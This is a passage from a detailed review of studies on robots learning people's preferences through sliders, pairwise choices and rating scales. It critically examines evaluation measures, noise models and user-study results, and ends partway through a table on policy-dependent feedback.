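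The paper offers a plausible explanation. Once the robot's estimate of a person's preference is nearly right, information gain favours trajectories that differ in ways the estimate leaves uncertain, and these tend to be mediocre by the person's own standards. As the estimate improved, the trajectories people had to rank did not get better and so gave little sign of progress, though people could press a button to see the robot's current best guess.

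This is good evidence that a method can be accurate in simulation without appealing to users. It doesn't prove that people rejected a method that had worked well for them. The simulated tasks differed from the real ones, and information gain may have learned less from the participants than from the simulated users. The study couldn't check this because the participants' weights were unknown. A forced ranking makes people state a preference, but it doesn't show whether they were judging the final motion, the effort or the motions they had to watch along the way.

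Time is easier to interpret, at least when people are paying attention. It also lets researchers compare forms of feedback that have nothing else in common. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people correct a robot in words, such as by telling it to move farther from the stove. They report that language feedback was 11.3% more time-efficient than pairwise choices and received a 23.9% higher subjective score. People giving language feedback watch one trajectory per answer instead of two, but phrasing the comment probably used up part of the time saved.

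People using sliders are also likely to spend most of their time watching the robot. The handovers in *Improving through Interaction* lasted nine seconds each. If someone watches two such clips and then takes two seconds to make a choice or five to set a slider, the totals are 20 and 23 seconds. The slider would then take 15% longer, well short of the doubling that would cancel its advantage in the driving simulation. With one-second clips, the same three-second difference would matter much more. Researchers should therefore record the time spent watching, replaying and answering separately. A quick answer may also be careless, so time is useful only alongside some measure of quality.

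### Giving participants a preference

Researchers can give participants an assigned preference. They choose the true weights, describe the goal to participants, and ask them to answer accordingly. Because the researchers know the true weights, they can use the same scores as in simulation.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 25 participants. To find the pairs that best separate the robot's competing guesses, its method varies both the trajectories and the surroundings, for example by rearranging objects on a table. In one task, participants had to keep a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from passing over electronics. In the other, they had to keep a delivery robot off asphalt roads. Participants made six pairwise choices per task.

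Tung and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. On a complete grid, this correlation equals the alignment calculated after multiplying each weight by the spread of its feature. It therefore improves on plain alignment when features have very different ranges, but it doesn't show which trajectory the robot will pick. The median correlation for CRED was .97 on the table and .78 on the roads. For pairs taken from random motions in random surroundings, it was .75 and .57. A third method, which mostly follows the robot's current best guess, reached .51 and .38.

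These scores depend on how well the weights match the instructions participants received. For the delivery robot, Tung and colleagues set weights of −5 for each unit of distance on asphalt, −2 on grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 for paved and concrete surfaces. Participants were told to avoid asphalt and that grass might be less energy-efficient. They could not infer from this that asphalt was two and a half times as bad as grass. A participant who considered it ten times as bad would have followed the instructions and still lowered the method's score.

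Participants may also ignore the instructions, which Tung and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for a few outliers in the table task. The score therefore reflects both how well the robot learns and how well participants follow instructions, a complication that doesn't exist with simulated users.

Merker and colleagues gave 12 participants four goals for a robot carrying coffee: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person. They also showed participants three trajectories that scored well under the true weights. The robot started with demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. A program generated these demonstrations, so the robot began with the same beliefs for every participant. This control would have been impossible if each participant had wanted something different.

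The study tested two aids. One was an informed prior, which makes the robot treat the neglected feature as unknown instead of relying on the faulty demonstrations. The other was a written request that participants focus on a particular feature, which it identified as the one the robot was unsure about. The study measured the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot rated highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. Each aid improved this score, and using both improved it most. The mean gain from using both was 5.84 times the standard deviation of the individual gains, which is very large for a study with people.

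The assigned goal probably contributed to this. A participant who is told that the robot should stay away from the laptop, and then told to focus on the laptop, only has to see which mug passes farther from it. Someone with her own preference would first have to decide how close is too close. Even with assigned goals, one participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

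Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, showed 101 participants an image of where a fork, a knife and a cup belonged around a plate, which leaves less room for interpretation than a sentence. Participants answered the robot's queries in part of the study, but the reported results cover only the parts in which they taught the robot by building pairs of better and worse arrangements. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In some rounds, the robot first showed them an "understanding statement", a pair of arrangements meant to convey what it had already learned. One version summarised the robot's belief, and the other, ToM-2, aimed to correct the participant's likely misconceptions about that belief.

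The image showed participants only part of what the true weights specify, although Mirenzi and Admoni assume it showed all of it. In their reward function, the loss for each object grows with the square of its distance from the right place. The image shows the right places, but the weights also specify whether a misplaced cup is worse than a misplaced fork.

The choice of score also affected the conclusions. ToM-2 statements led to higher final alignment than the summaries, by 0.24 standard deviations of the within-participant differences. Their advantage was 0.07 standard deviations when the score was the regret that participants removed in their own rounds, which could easily be chance. Final alignment also includes what the robot learned from the co-teacher, so the two scores differ in whose teaching they count as well as in what they measure.

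### Checking opinions against a known truth

When researchers assign people a preference, they can also check whether people's opinions improve with the robot's accuracy. The results are mixed, but in the study by Tung and colleagues, the most accurate method also had the lowest workload, and its median rating for ease of comparison was 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the others.

In the study by Merker and colleagues, the informed prior on its own clearly improved what the robot learned but barely changed the workload participants reported, which was 25.1 with it and 24.7 without it. The explanations lowered workload to about 17 and made the queries easier to answer. Despite a very large gain in learning, the final ranking showed no reliable preference among the four versions. The two with explanations had better average ranks, and twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate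 preference. Some participants said they liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the goals on their own.

This is understandable, because participants rated the queries and couldn't tell from a query whether the robot's estimate had improved. Ease and workload are worth measuring because people may abandon an interface that tires them, but these measures can't replace a measure of accuracy.

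### What an assigned preference leaves out

A study of people's own preferences can reveal problems that assigned preferences rule out. A participant may care about something that the robot has no feature for. She may not know what she wants until she has seen several trajectories, or her tastes may not fit a weighted sum. Researchers build an assigned preference from the robot's own features, usually as a weighted sum, so these problems can't come up unless participants stray from the instructions. A person with an assigned preference resembles a simulated user in this respect, though she still has to watch the videos, notice the relevant differences and give an answer.

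Assigned goals also cover few preferences. Tung and colleagues used ten sets of weights in simulation, chosen to be as different as possible, but only one set for each task in their user study. A method that happens to suit that set will look better than it would with 25 people who all want different things.

Assigned preferences pose a particular problem for sliders, which none of these three studies used. Participants told to "avoid electronics" can usually choose between two trajectories, but the instruction doesn't specify whether to leave the marker at 0.4 or 0.8. Researchers could add exact trade-offs, for example that one pass over the laptop is as bad as ten extra seconds, but the study would then measure how well participants apply a formula instead of how they express the strength of a preference. Without such trade-offs, the researchers' weights imply a correct slider position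 that participants have no way to know. Assigned preferences are therefore better suited to testing whether people choose the right trajectory than how far they move the marker.

| Measure | Needs true weights? | Usable with people? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | Yes | Only with an assigned preference | The same alignment can lead to good or bad trajectories |
| Relative reward, regret | Yes | Only with an assigned preference | A good result in one situation may not carry over to another |
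| Correlation of true and learned rewards | Yes | Only with an assigned preference | Doesn't show which trajectory the robot will pick |
| Held-out log-likelihood | No | Yes | Depends on the held-out queries and on the formula for how people answer |
| Prediction accuracy | No | Yes | Ignores confidence, and easy queries inflate it |
| Agreement with oneself | No | Yes | People can be consistently wrong or remember their first answer |
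| Rating of the final trajectory | No | Yes | People may not know that a better trajectory exists |
| Ease and expressiveness | No | Yes | Depends on wording and may not follow accuracy |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | No | Yes | The average can hide a change in mental demand |
| Perceived adaptation | No | Yes | The robot can learn without appearing to improve |
| Forced ranking of methods | No | Yes | Doesn't reveal why people prefer a method |
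| Answer time | No | Yes | Fast answers may be careless, and watching may take up most of the time |

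## What happened when people used the slider?

Wilde and colleagues ran two studies with the drink-serving task, one with 18 participants and one with 14. In both, the robot predicted people's later slider answers much better after learning from the slider than from soft choices. But participants found the slider harder to use and did not clearly prefer the motions the robot learned from it. So the case for the slider rests on the prediction scores, which need a closer look.

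### How the two studies worked

Everyone took part remotely because of the pandemic. An online interface played two videos of the Fetch robot and had a button to restart both together. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to train the robot to bring the drink in the way they preferred, and to pay attention to five things: the drink, the direction of the pan, the route past it, the height and the speed.

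After reading the instructions and passing a short quiz, participants filled in a form with their preference on each of the five factors, to encourage consistent answers. The studies therefore tested people who had already thought about each factor separately. They still had to work out during the queries how much one factor mattered compared with another, such as speed compared with the drink.

The first study compared soft choice with random queries, the slider with random queries, and the slider with information gain. The second compared soft choice and the slider, both with information gain. For each method, participants answered ten queries, then saw the trajectory that scored highest under the learned weights. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it fitted their preferences.

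Participants also answered ten random slider queries, which were used for validation and not for learning. In total, each person answered 40 queries in the first study and 30 in the second, with the sets in random order. At the end, they rated how easy and how expressive each form of answer was.

Wilde and colleagues had made six predictions:

| Prediction | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| The robot learns faster from the slider than from soft choice | Supported |
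| The robot learns faster with information gain than with random queries | Supported |
| People prefer the final trajectories from information gain to those from random queries | Supported, at p ≈ .05 |
| People prefer the final trajectories from the slider to those from soft choice | Undecided |
| People find the slider as easy as soft choice | Rejected |
| People find the slider as expressive as soft choice | Partly supported |

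The last prediction is surprisingly modest, since the reason for building a slider was to let people express more than a choice does.

### The results

The log-likelihoods below are totals over all ten validation answers, so they are about ten times as large as the per-answer averages in the previous section. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Study | Method | Held-out log-likelihood | Rating of final trajectory |
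|---|---|---|---|
| First | Slider, information gain | −29.7 ± 1.2 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| First | Slider, random | −36.2 ± 2.2 | 3.6 ± 0.3 |
| First | Soft choice, random | −51.2 ± 3.5 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| Second | Slider, information gain | −28.8 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |
| Second | Soft choice, information gain | −46.0 ± 3.1 | 4.2 ± 0.3 |

When both picked queries the same way, the slider beat soft choice by 15.0 in the first study and 17.2 in the second. Information gain beat random queries by 6.5. All three differences had p-values below .001. The slider with information gain scored almost the same in both groups, which makes a fluke less likely.

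If the logarithms are natural, a lead of 15.0 over ten answers means that the slider model gave the actual answers, on geometric average, about 4.5 times as much probability as the soft choice model did. That is a large improvement in predicting slider positions.

The ratings of the final trajectory gave a different result for soft choice, which scored 0.3 higher in the first study and 0.3 lower in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Information gain again did better than random queries. After fitting a normal distribution to the ratings, Wilde and colleagues calculate that information gain was 1.95 times as likely as random queries to get the better rating, or roughly two chances in three.

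Participants clearly thought that soft choice was easier:

| | Slider | Soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, first study | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 0.2 |
| Ease, second study | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |
| Expressiveness, first study | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 0.2 |
| Expressiveness, second study | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 4.3 ± 0.2 |

Wilde and colleagues call this a minor loss of ease that the better learning outweighs. A full point on a 1-to-5 scale does not look minor, though 3.6 is still on the "easy" side of the middle. Participants also answered more slider queries than soft choices (30 against 10 in the first study, 20 against 10 in the second), because the validation queries used the slider. They may have grown tired of it or more comfortable with it, so the effect on the ratings is unclear.

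The expressiveness ratings surprised Wilde and colleagues, who suggest that a better interface might help, as might choosing queries that make more use of the slider's range. A simpler possibility is that people judged expressiveness by whether they could say what they wanted to, and a button is enough for someone who just wants to say "the left one".

### Where the noise level came from

To interpret an answer, the robot needs a value for the noise level, σ. Wilde and colleagues chose it with a pilot study of three men aged 27 to 40. Each man answered 30 random queries in three sets: ten with the slider, ten with soft choice and another ten with the slider. The software learned from one slider set and the soft choices, then predicted the answers in the other slider set. They repeated this for every noise level from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Because 0.35 gave the best predictions, Wilde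 and colleagues used it for all 32 participants and both forms of answer.

The main driving simulation used a noise level of 0.1. At that level, a customer who would choose 0.3 if she made no error is much less likely to end up on the wrong side of the middle than at a noise level of 0.35. On a slider with steps of 0.1, positions from −0.05 to 0.05 round to 0, so her error would have to be below −0.35. That is 3.5 standard deviations below zero at a noise level of 0.1, but only one at 0.35.

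| Where the marker lands, true position 0.3 | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 0.02% | 16% |
| Exactly in the middle | 0.6% | 8% |
| Correct side | 99.4% | 76% |
| Within one step of 0.3 | 87% | 33% |

The simulated drivers in the main experiment almost never got the direction of a mild preference wrong, while the robot's model of people in the user studies put the chance of that error at about one in six.

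The value 0.35 is where one particular formula best predicted 30 answers from three people, so it reflects any mismatch between that formula and the way they answered, as well as their error in placing the marker. Wilde and colleagues say that the high value suggests their model may be inaccurate. They propose learning the noise level separately for each user or replacing the Gaussian error with something else.

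The pilot may also have given the slider a small advantage. Wilde and colleagues picked the noise level that best predicted slider answers, then used it to interpret soft choices too. Another level might have suited soft choice better.

### How good were the predictions?

A uniform guess over the 21 slider positions scores −30.4 on ten answers in natural logarithms. The slider with information gain, the paper's best method, scored −29.7 and −28.8. If the paper uses natural logarithms, this method predicted the marker's exact position barely better than a uniform guess, and the slider with random queries did worse than a uniform guess.

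The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm in this score. It uses "log" to define the score and "log2" in the formula for information gain, which suggests that the bases differ, and "log" usually means the natural logarithm in scientific software. In base 2, the uniform guess would score −43.9, and both slider methods would beat it comfortably.

The customer's random errors limit how well a robot can do. Even if she follows the slider formula exactly, with a noise level of 0.35, and the robot knows her weights and saturation value, it can't predict those errors.

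| Expected score on ten answers | Natural logarithms | Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | −30.4 | −43.9 |
| Robot that knows everything, all true positions at 0 | −26.7 | −38.5 |
| Robot that knows everything, all true positions at 1 or −1 | −15.4 | −22.2 |

With this much noise, even perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would predict their answers only slightly better than a uniform guess when those preferences are weak. A score near the uniform guess is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems.

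The comparison with a uniform guess also assumes that the model's probabilities for the 21 positions add up to 1. They do if taken directly from the paper's user model. But the paper gives the matching expression only up to a constant, because it uses the expression to infer the error-free position from an answer. If the software rescaled the expression, every method's score for a given participant would shift by the same amount. The slider's lead would stay the same, but −30.4 would no longer be the right benchmark.

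Even taken at face value, a score of about −30 can come from a robot that usually predicts which trajectory the customer prefers. If the robot predicts a position of 0.5 on all ten queries, and she answers 0.5 eight times and −0.5 twice, it picks the right trajectory eight times out of ten. It still scores −29.9, because each of the two misses subtracts about 6.2. A uniform guess, which favors neither trajectory, would score only slightly lower.

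Wilde and colleagues do not report how often the learned models picked the preferred trajectory, which would have been easier to interpret than log-likelihoods. Judged by log-likelihood, the slider models were better than the soft choice models at this task, whichever base the logarithm uses. Soft choice scored below the uniform guess in both studies with either base, though only by 2.1 in the second study with base 2.

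### Did the slider win because the test used sliders?

All ten validation answers were given on the slider, and only the models trained on slider answers had data on how that person used it. That alone could have given those models an advantage.

Wilde and colleagues anticipated this objection and reanalysed the first study using both types of answer for validation. They stopped learning after seven queries for each method, which left the last three soft choices from the random soft choice condition unused. They combined these with three slider answers from the original validation set. Both slider methods still beat soft choice (p < .05), but the lead of information gain over random queries was no longer statistically significant (p = .098). They conclude that the slider's advantage doesn't come from the type of answer in the validation set.

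That conclusion is too strong. Three of the six answers in the mixed test are still slider answers, and they count for more than half of the score. A uniform guess has a loss of 3.04 on a slider answer but only 1.10 on a soft choice, so the slider answers would account for almost three-quarters of its total loss. The soft choice model could match the others on the soft choices and still score worse overall if it did very badly on the slider answers. Separate scores for the two types of answer would have shown whether this happened, but the paper gives only the combined result.

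The check also leaves out the second study, so it doesn't cover soft choice with information gain, the stronger version of the competitor. On the other hand, the three soft choices came from the same set of ten as the seven that the soft choice model learned from, which should have helped soft choice if people's answers drift during a session. The mixed test makes it less likely that the validation format explains the whole lead, but it can't show how much of the lead would remain in a test made up entirely of choices.

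### Why did soft choice score so badly?

The gap between the interfaces was much smaller in simulation. When Wilde and colleagues simulated drivers with a noise level of 0.3, the slider and soft choice had almost the same log-likelihood, and their simulations of the drink task followed the same trend. With real people and a similar noise level in the model, the log-likelihoods were 15 to 17 apart. Apparently, the participants' answers differed from the simulated ones in some way that hurt the soft choice model.

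One possible cause is saturation, though this explanation is inferred from the model and Wilde and colleagues do not test it. Ten soft choices give the robot little information about how readily a customer pushes the marker to the end. "A" covers every position above 0.5, so a customer who would stop at 0.6 and one who would go to 1 give the same answer.

But ignorance alone should not put the soft choice score so far behind. The score averages the probability of the ten answers over all the weights and saturation values that the robot still considers plausible. If the robot assigned a tenth of its probability to values that predicted the answers as well as the slider model did, the soft choice score would be at most 2.3 below the slider model's, in natural logarithms. A gap of 15 or more means the robot is almost certain of values that predict badly, unless the software's approximation of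 the average missed the good ones.

People may have caused this by not using the "about equal" button as the formula predicts. For a customer whose slider position would be 0.3, with a noise level of 0.35, the formula predicts "about equal" 71% of the time and "A" only 28% of the time. But a real person who slightly prefers A may just click "A". If she does this consistently, the robot will infer that her preferences are strong or that she saturates early, and will predict that she pushes the slider to the end on the validation queries. When she leaves the marker at 0.1 instead, the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.4%, or a log-likelihood of −5.5. The average for soft choice in the first study was −5.1 per answer.

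The ratings fit this explanation. Saturation doesn't affect which trajectory is best, so a robot can be badly wrong about it and still serve the drink correctly. In the first study, the soft choice model had by far the worst prediction score, but participants rated its final trajectory 3.9 out of 5, close to the ratings for the slider methods. Participants should have noticed if the robot had misunderstood what they wanted.

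The explanation could still be wrong. Wilde and colleagues do not report how often participants answered "about equal" or where they left the marker, and either would be a good test. If people rarely used "about equal" but often left the slider between −0.5 and 0.5, the robot was misinterpreting their soft choices. A better formula for soft choice would then fix the problem, and might remove much of the slider's advantage.

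### Was the task too easy?

Wilde and colleagues offer another reason why better predictions did not lead to better ratings. Mean ratings were around 4 out of 5, and higher when the robot picked its queries by information gain. They take this to mean that ten queries were enough to find a trajectory people liked with either interface, so a more complex task might be needed to show a difference between the two. In the driving simulation, too, soft choice already led to nearly optimal driving.

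They also point out that the two measures test different things. The rating covers only the robot's top-ranked trajectory, while the log-likelihood depends on random pairs, most of which contain no trajectory that the customer would call ideal. Knowing how she ranks mediocre options is useful when, for example, the orange juice has run out and someone is standing behind the pan, so the robot has to choose between second-best trajectories. The slider's better predictions help with that choice if the robot has learned how she ranks those trajectories, but not if it has only learned how far she drags a marker.

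The explanation works best for the second study, where ratings of 4.5 and 4.2 left little room for improvement. It is less convincing for the first, where the slider with random queries averaged only 3.6 and soft choice with random queries was rated slightly higher despite its far lower prediction score. The ratings were also sensitive enough to suggest a difference between information gain and random queries. With standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3, the studies could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either interface.

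A baseline would have helped here. Participants had already written on a form which drink they wanted and how fast and high the arm should move, so Wilde and colleagues could have shown them a trajectory that matched those answers. If people had also given that trajectory a 4, the task would indeed have been too easy to be a good test of any of the methods, because the robot could have done as well by reading the form.

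### Sliders that show what each position does

People might find a slider easier if they could see the effect of moving it. In *PECAN*, Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey (2024) built a slider that sets the robot's style directly. Their software learns from demonstrations of several tasks and arranges the styles along a line from one extreme to the other. In their first study, the style was how far a robot arm stayed from the person while it handed over a plate, placed a cup or poured coffee.

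Fourteen participants had to reach target distances that the researchers picked at random. For the plate and the cup, they could preview the motion in simulation before running it on the real arm. For the coffee, they had to rely on what they had learned about the slider. Participants needed fewer attempts with PECAN than with SeGMA, an earlier method whose slider could produce different styles in different tasks. Eleven of the 14 preferred PECAN, and five complained that SeGMA's slider was inconsistent from task to task.

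Nemlekar and colleagues then compared direct control with learning from pairwise choices. In a driving simulation, participants had to reach a target speed and following distance. With PECAN, they clicked a point in a square and watched the result. With the other method, they chose between two trajectories that the robot picked for information gain.

| | First driving study | Follow-up with practice |
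|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 others |
| Mean attempts with PECAN (clicks) | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean attempts with pairwise choice (queries) | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Participants who preferred PECAN | 7 | 9 |
| Preference rating out of 7, PECAN and pairwise choice | 5.6 and 4.9 | 5.7 and 2.1 |

The differences in attempts and preference ratings were statistically significant only in the follow-up, whose participants had first practised for ten minutes with each method. Attempts are for one target in the first study and averages over four in the follow-up. Practice probably helped, since many people skipped the exploratory clicks they had made while practising. But the follow-up also had younger participants, more targets and a limit of ten attempts per target, so practice may not be the only reason.

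Some participants in the follow-up disliked that distances in the square were not proportional to changes in driving. They could usually tell which way to move, but not how far. In the first driving study, some participants preferred pairwise choices because they could sit back and pick the better option.

These results do not show that a comparison slider works better than soft choice. Direct control suits a task with a numerical target, and PECAN users get immediate feedback on every click. In the drink task, customers saw a learned trajectory only after each set of ten answers, so they could not tell what moving the marker from 0.4 to 0.8 had changed. Practice might make that kind of slider feel more familiar, but it would not teach people how the robot uses the marker's position.

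### Has anyone repeated the test?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the central test, in which people compare robot trajectories on a slider and the robot learns a reward function from their answers. Recent studies of robot preference learning have used simpler questions. Tung and colleagues asked people to choose between two trajectories, and *Improving through Interaction* asked them to rank three, a number it justifies by the limits of working memory.

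The closest recent example is *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026). Ten participants compared pairs of robot clips on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing which method produced each clip. One clip came from a system that turns videos of people into robot motions, and the other from a person controlling the robot remotely. The video-based clips won about 70% of all comparisons and 80% of those that were not ties, which means roughly 13% were ties. Participants could evidently pick a side most of the time, even with a neutral answer available. But the ratings were meant to judge the quality of the clips, and no robot learned from them, so the study did not test whether they would have been more useful than choices.

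In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), participants rated how human a simulated robot's handwriting looked. They rated one character at a time on a continuous scale, from the original font on the left to human writing on the right. These ends gave them concrete reference points, which a customer comparing two ways of serving a drink doesn't have.

Some evidence from outside robotics supports asking people how far apart their options are. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of giving feedback in an online study with 360 participants, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. It recommends letting people rank several options at once and show the distance between them. The paper is dated 2026 but was written in 2022, and its results may not carry over to robot videos,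 which take longer to compare than images.

All six of their interfaces also included an "I don't know" button, but the slider in the drink task had no equivalent. A customer who couldn't tell which of two trajectories she preferred would probably leave the marker in the middle, and the robot would treat this as evidence that she valued them equally.

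## How do people use a slider or rating scale differently from a simulated user?

A customer may leave the marker in the middle because she can't decide, which the simulated user of Wilde and colleagues never does. The noise level of 0.35 in their pilot suggests that people also depart from the simulated user's formula in other ways, but we can't tell which ones from a single number. The formula makes several assumptions about how people answer, each in a different term.

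| Assumption | Term in the formula | A customer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and have a constant size | The noise, with one σ and a new draw for every query | Answers carefully at first, then gets careless |
| Equal steps on the bar mean equal differences in reward | The straight line from the middle of the bar to its end | Moves to 0.3 for a slight preference, but needs a much stronger one to reach 0.6 |
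| Saturation never changes | α, one number for each person | Uses the ends freely at first and hardly ever later |
| Earlier motions don't matter | The reward difference, which depends only on the current pair | Favours a trajectory because it improves on the last few |
| The marker shows what she wants | The weights | Gives partial credit by a rule of her own |

Most of the human evidence on these assumptions comes from people who scored one motion or action at a time, and some of it doesn't apply to a slider that compares two trajectories. If a customer becomes more generous and raises her score for every trajectory by the same amount, the difference between any two scores stays the same, so her slider marker shouldn't move. But if she spreads her scores further apart, the differences grow and the marker moves.

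### Scoring the same clip twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 online workers to judge a robot arm that was trying to press a button. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. Everyone watched 200 three-second clips, each showing a single action. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. Nobody told the workers this, and three roboticists who tried the task beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

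| Form of answer | Average agreement with own first answer | Agreement if all answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

(The last column is simple arithmetic and treats every answer as equally likely. People favour some answers, so the true chance rates are probably higher.)

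Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad answers if scores within two points of each other count as agreement. That allowance is generous, because a worker who first answered 5 could then give any of five scores out of eleven and still count as consistent. But agreement between scores is at least as far above chance as agreement between good-or-bad answers, so the scores contain usable information.

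The percentages also suggest that the typical size of errors varied. If the gap between a worker's two scores followed the same normal curve for everyone, 25.2% exact agreement would imply about 89% agreement within two points. The actual figure was 77.7%, so large mismatches were more common than a single normal curve predicts. Some workers were probably much more consistent than others, and some may have occasionally clicked the wrong number. To reproduce this pattern, simulated users would need a separate σ for each person and occasional large errors.

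On a bar from −1 to 1, these mismatches would correspond to a noise level of very roughly 0.2 to 0.3. If comparing two trajectories is about as hard as scoring one action, inconsistency alone could account for much of the 0.35 in the slider pilot. That assumption is doubtful, since the workers scored tiny movements of an arm and the pilot participants compared whole trajectories.

The errors were not independent either. Of the 45 workers who gave scores, 41 shifted their average by more than half a point between the two halves, 25 upwards and 16 downwards. Independent errors would mostly cancel over 100 clips, so only a few workers in a hundred should have shifted that much. To reproduce this, a simulated user would need a second random term that stays the same for a whole session. With a comparison slider, a general rise in generosity should cancel out, but a customer could still lean towards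 one side of the bar for the whole session. The formula has no term for that, so the robot would mistake it for a preference.

The finer scale took hardly any longer to use. The whole task took 29 minutes and 56 seconds on average with scores and 29 minutes and 22 seconds with "good" or "bad", a difference of less than 0.2 seconds per clip. But these workers clicked on a number instead of dragging a marker.

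### What the distance between two scores means

Going from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale may feel different from going from 3 to 5. Yu and colleagues give this example to explain why a robot shouldn't use scores directly as rewards, but they didn't measure whether people's steps are unequal. If they are, the slider formula would need a curve instead of a straight line, perhaps a different one for each person.

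Their training experiment does show that software can go wrong by taking scores literally. They used TAMER, an algorithm that treats a person's feedback as the reward, to train one robot controller on each worker's answers. Some workers answered "good" or "bad", while others chose from eleven scores, from which the researchers subtracted 5 so that low scores became punishments. The controllers trained on scores earned about 0.9 points less on average than those trained on "good" or "bad", on a measure that runs from −50 to 14.

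A generous worker shows what can go wrong. If her scores run from 6 to 10, subtracting 5 rewards the robot for everything it does, including moving away from the button. The correction that Yu and colleagues propose, called STEADY, works out from each worker's own scores what counts as good:

- It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a "good" pile and a "bad" pile.
- It puts each new score in whichever pile leaves the two piles further apart.
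- It gives more weight to scores that lie far from the opposite pile and less to those near it, and it moves scores between the piles when they overlap too much.

The generous worker's 6s now count as "bad". With STEADY, the controllers earned 5.12 points more than with raw scores and 4.22 more than with "good" or "bad" ratings.

A comparison slider doesn't need the sorting, because the middle of the bar already separates "A is better" from "B is better". The weighting is more relevant, because if a customer rarely goes past 0.5, the robot should treat her answer of 0.4 as a strong preference. The saturation value is meant to correct for this, but it can do so only within limits.

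### How much of the scale people use

The formula limits α to at most 1, so every simulated user moves the marker to the end of the slider, apart from random error, for the pair of trajectories with the largest reward difference. A cautious customer who never goes past 0.5, even for that pair, would need an α of 2. The robot's model excludes that value, so the robot will tend to underestimate how much she cares about whatever distinguishes the two trajectories.

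People differ a great deal in how they use a rating scale when they can choose the number of levels. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight participants to sort clips of simulated robots into quality classes. The robots were an arm reaching for a target and a single leg trying to hop forward. Participants decided how many classes to use and could add a lower one if a clip was worse than any they had seen. Each participant ended up with between 4 and 12 classes, and the number of clips in a class ranged from one to many.

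People still rate differently when researchers give them all the same scale. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10. Some used only four of the ten numbers, and others used all of them. Among the workers who judged the button-pressing robot, the typical person's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others. For ratings of "good" or "bad", the figure was 58%.

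In the slider formula, this variety would affect the rounding as well as α. Someone who thinks in four classes rounds much more coarsely than to the nearest 0.1, whatever steps the bar allows. Each of her answers contains at most two bits of information, less than half the maximum for a slider with 21 positions. Her rounding errors also aren't random, because she rounds the same pair to the same place every time.

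Classes with only one clip can distort what the robot learns. R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, draws one clip from each class at every training step and adjusts the reward function to rank the clips in the order of their classes. It uses a clip alone in its class at every step, but uses each clip in a class of 25 at only about one step in 25. If the participant misjudged the lone clip, that mistake has far too much influence on the reward function.

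R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. An older rating method pulls all clips in the same class towards the same value. When both learned from the participants' ratings, R4 produced much better robots. The hopping leg, for example, reached an average score of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. This shows that a robot can learn well from ratings without information about how far apart the classes are. It doesn't prove that the participants' steps were unequal, because R4 also did better with simulated ratings.

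A slider user can't add a class at the bottom. If she has already pushed the marker to the end when a much stronger contrast comes up, she can only repeat that answer or start saving the ends for such cases, which changes her α mid-session. Kharyal and colleagues build a similar change into some of their simulated raters. Early in training, when the robot does almost everything badly, these raters distinguish several degrees of bad. As the robot improves, they merge those degrees into one class. The idea comes from health research, where patients' standards for judging their own condition can change over time.

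### Scoring an improvement

In the slider formula, the same pair of trajectories always gives the same answer, apart from noise. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people score an action the same way regardless of what the learner did before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, they set a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The slider started in the middle, at "Do Nothing", and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

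The dog walked to the goal three times. On the first two walks, one group of participants saw a "bad" dog that went straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a longer detour around them than necessary, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every group saw the "alright" dog's detour. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the groups' scores for the first step of that walk.

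| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Mean on a bar from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 0.20 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | −0.37 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | −0.22 |

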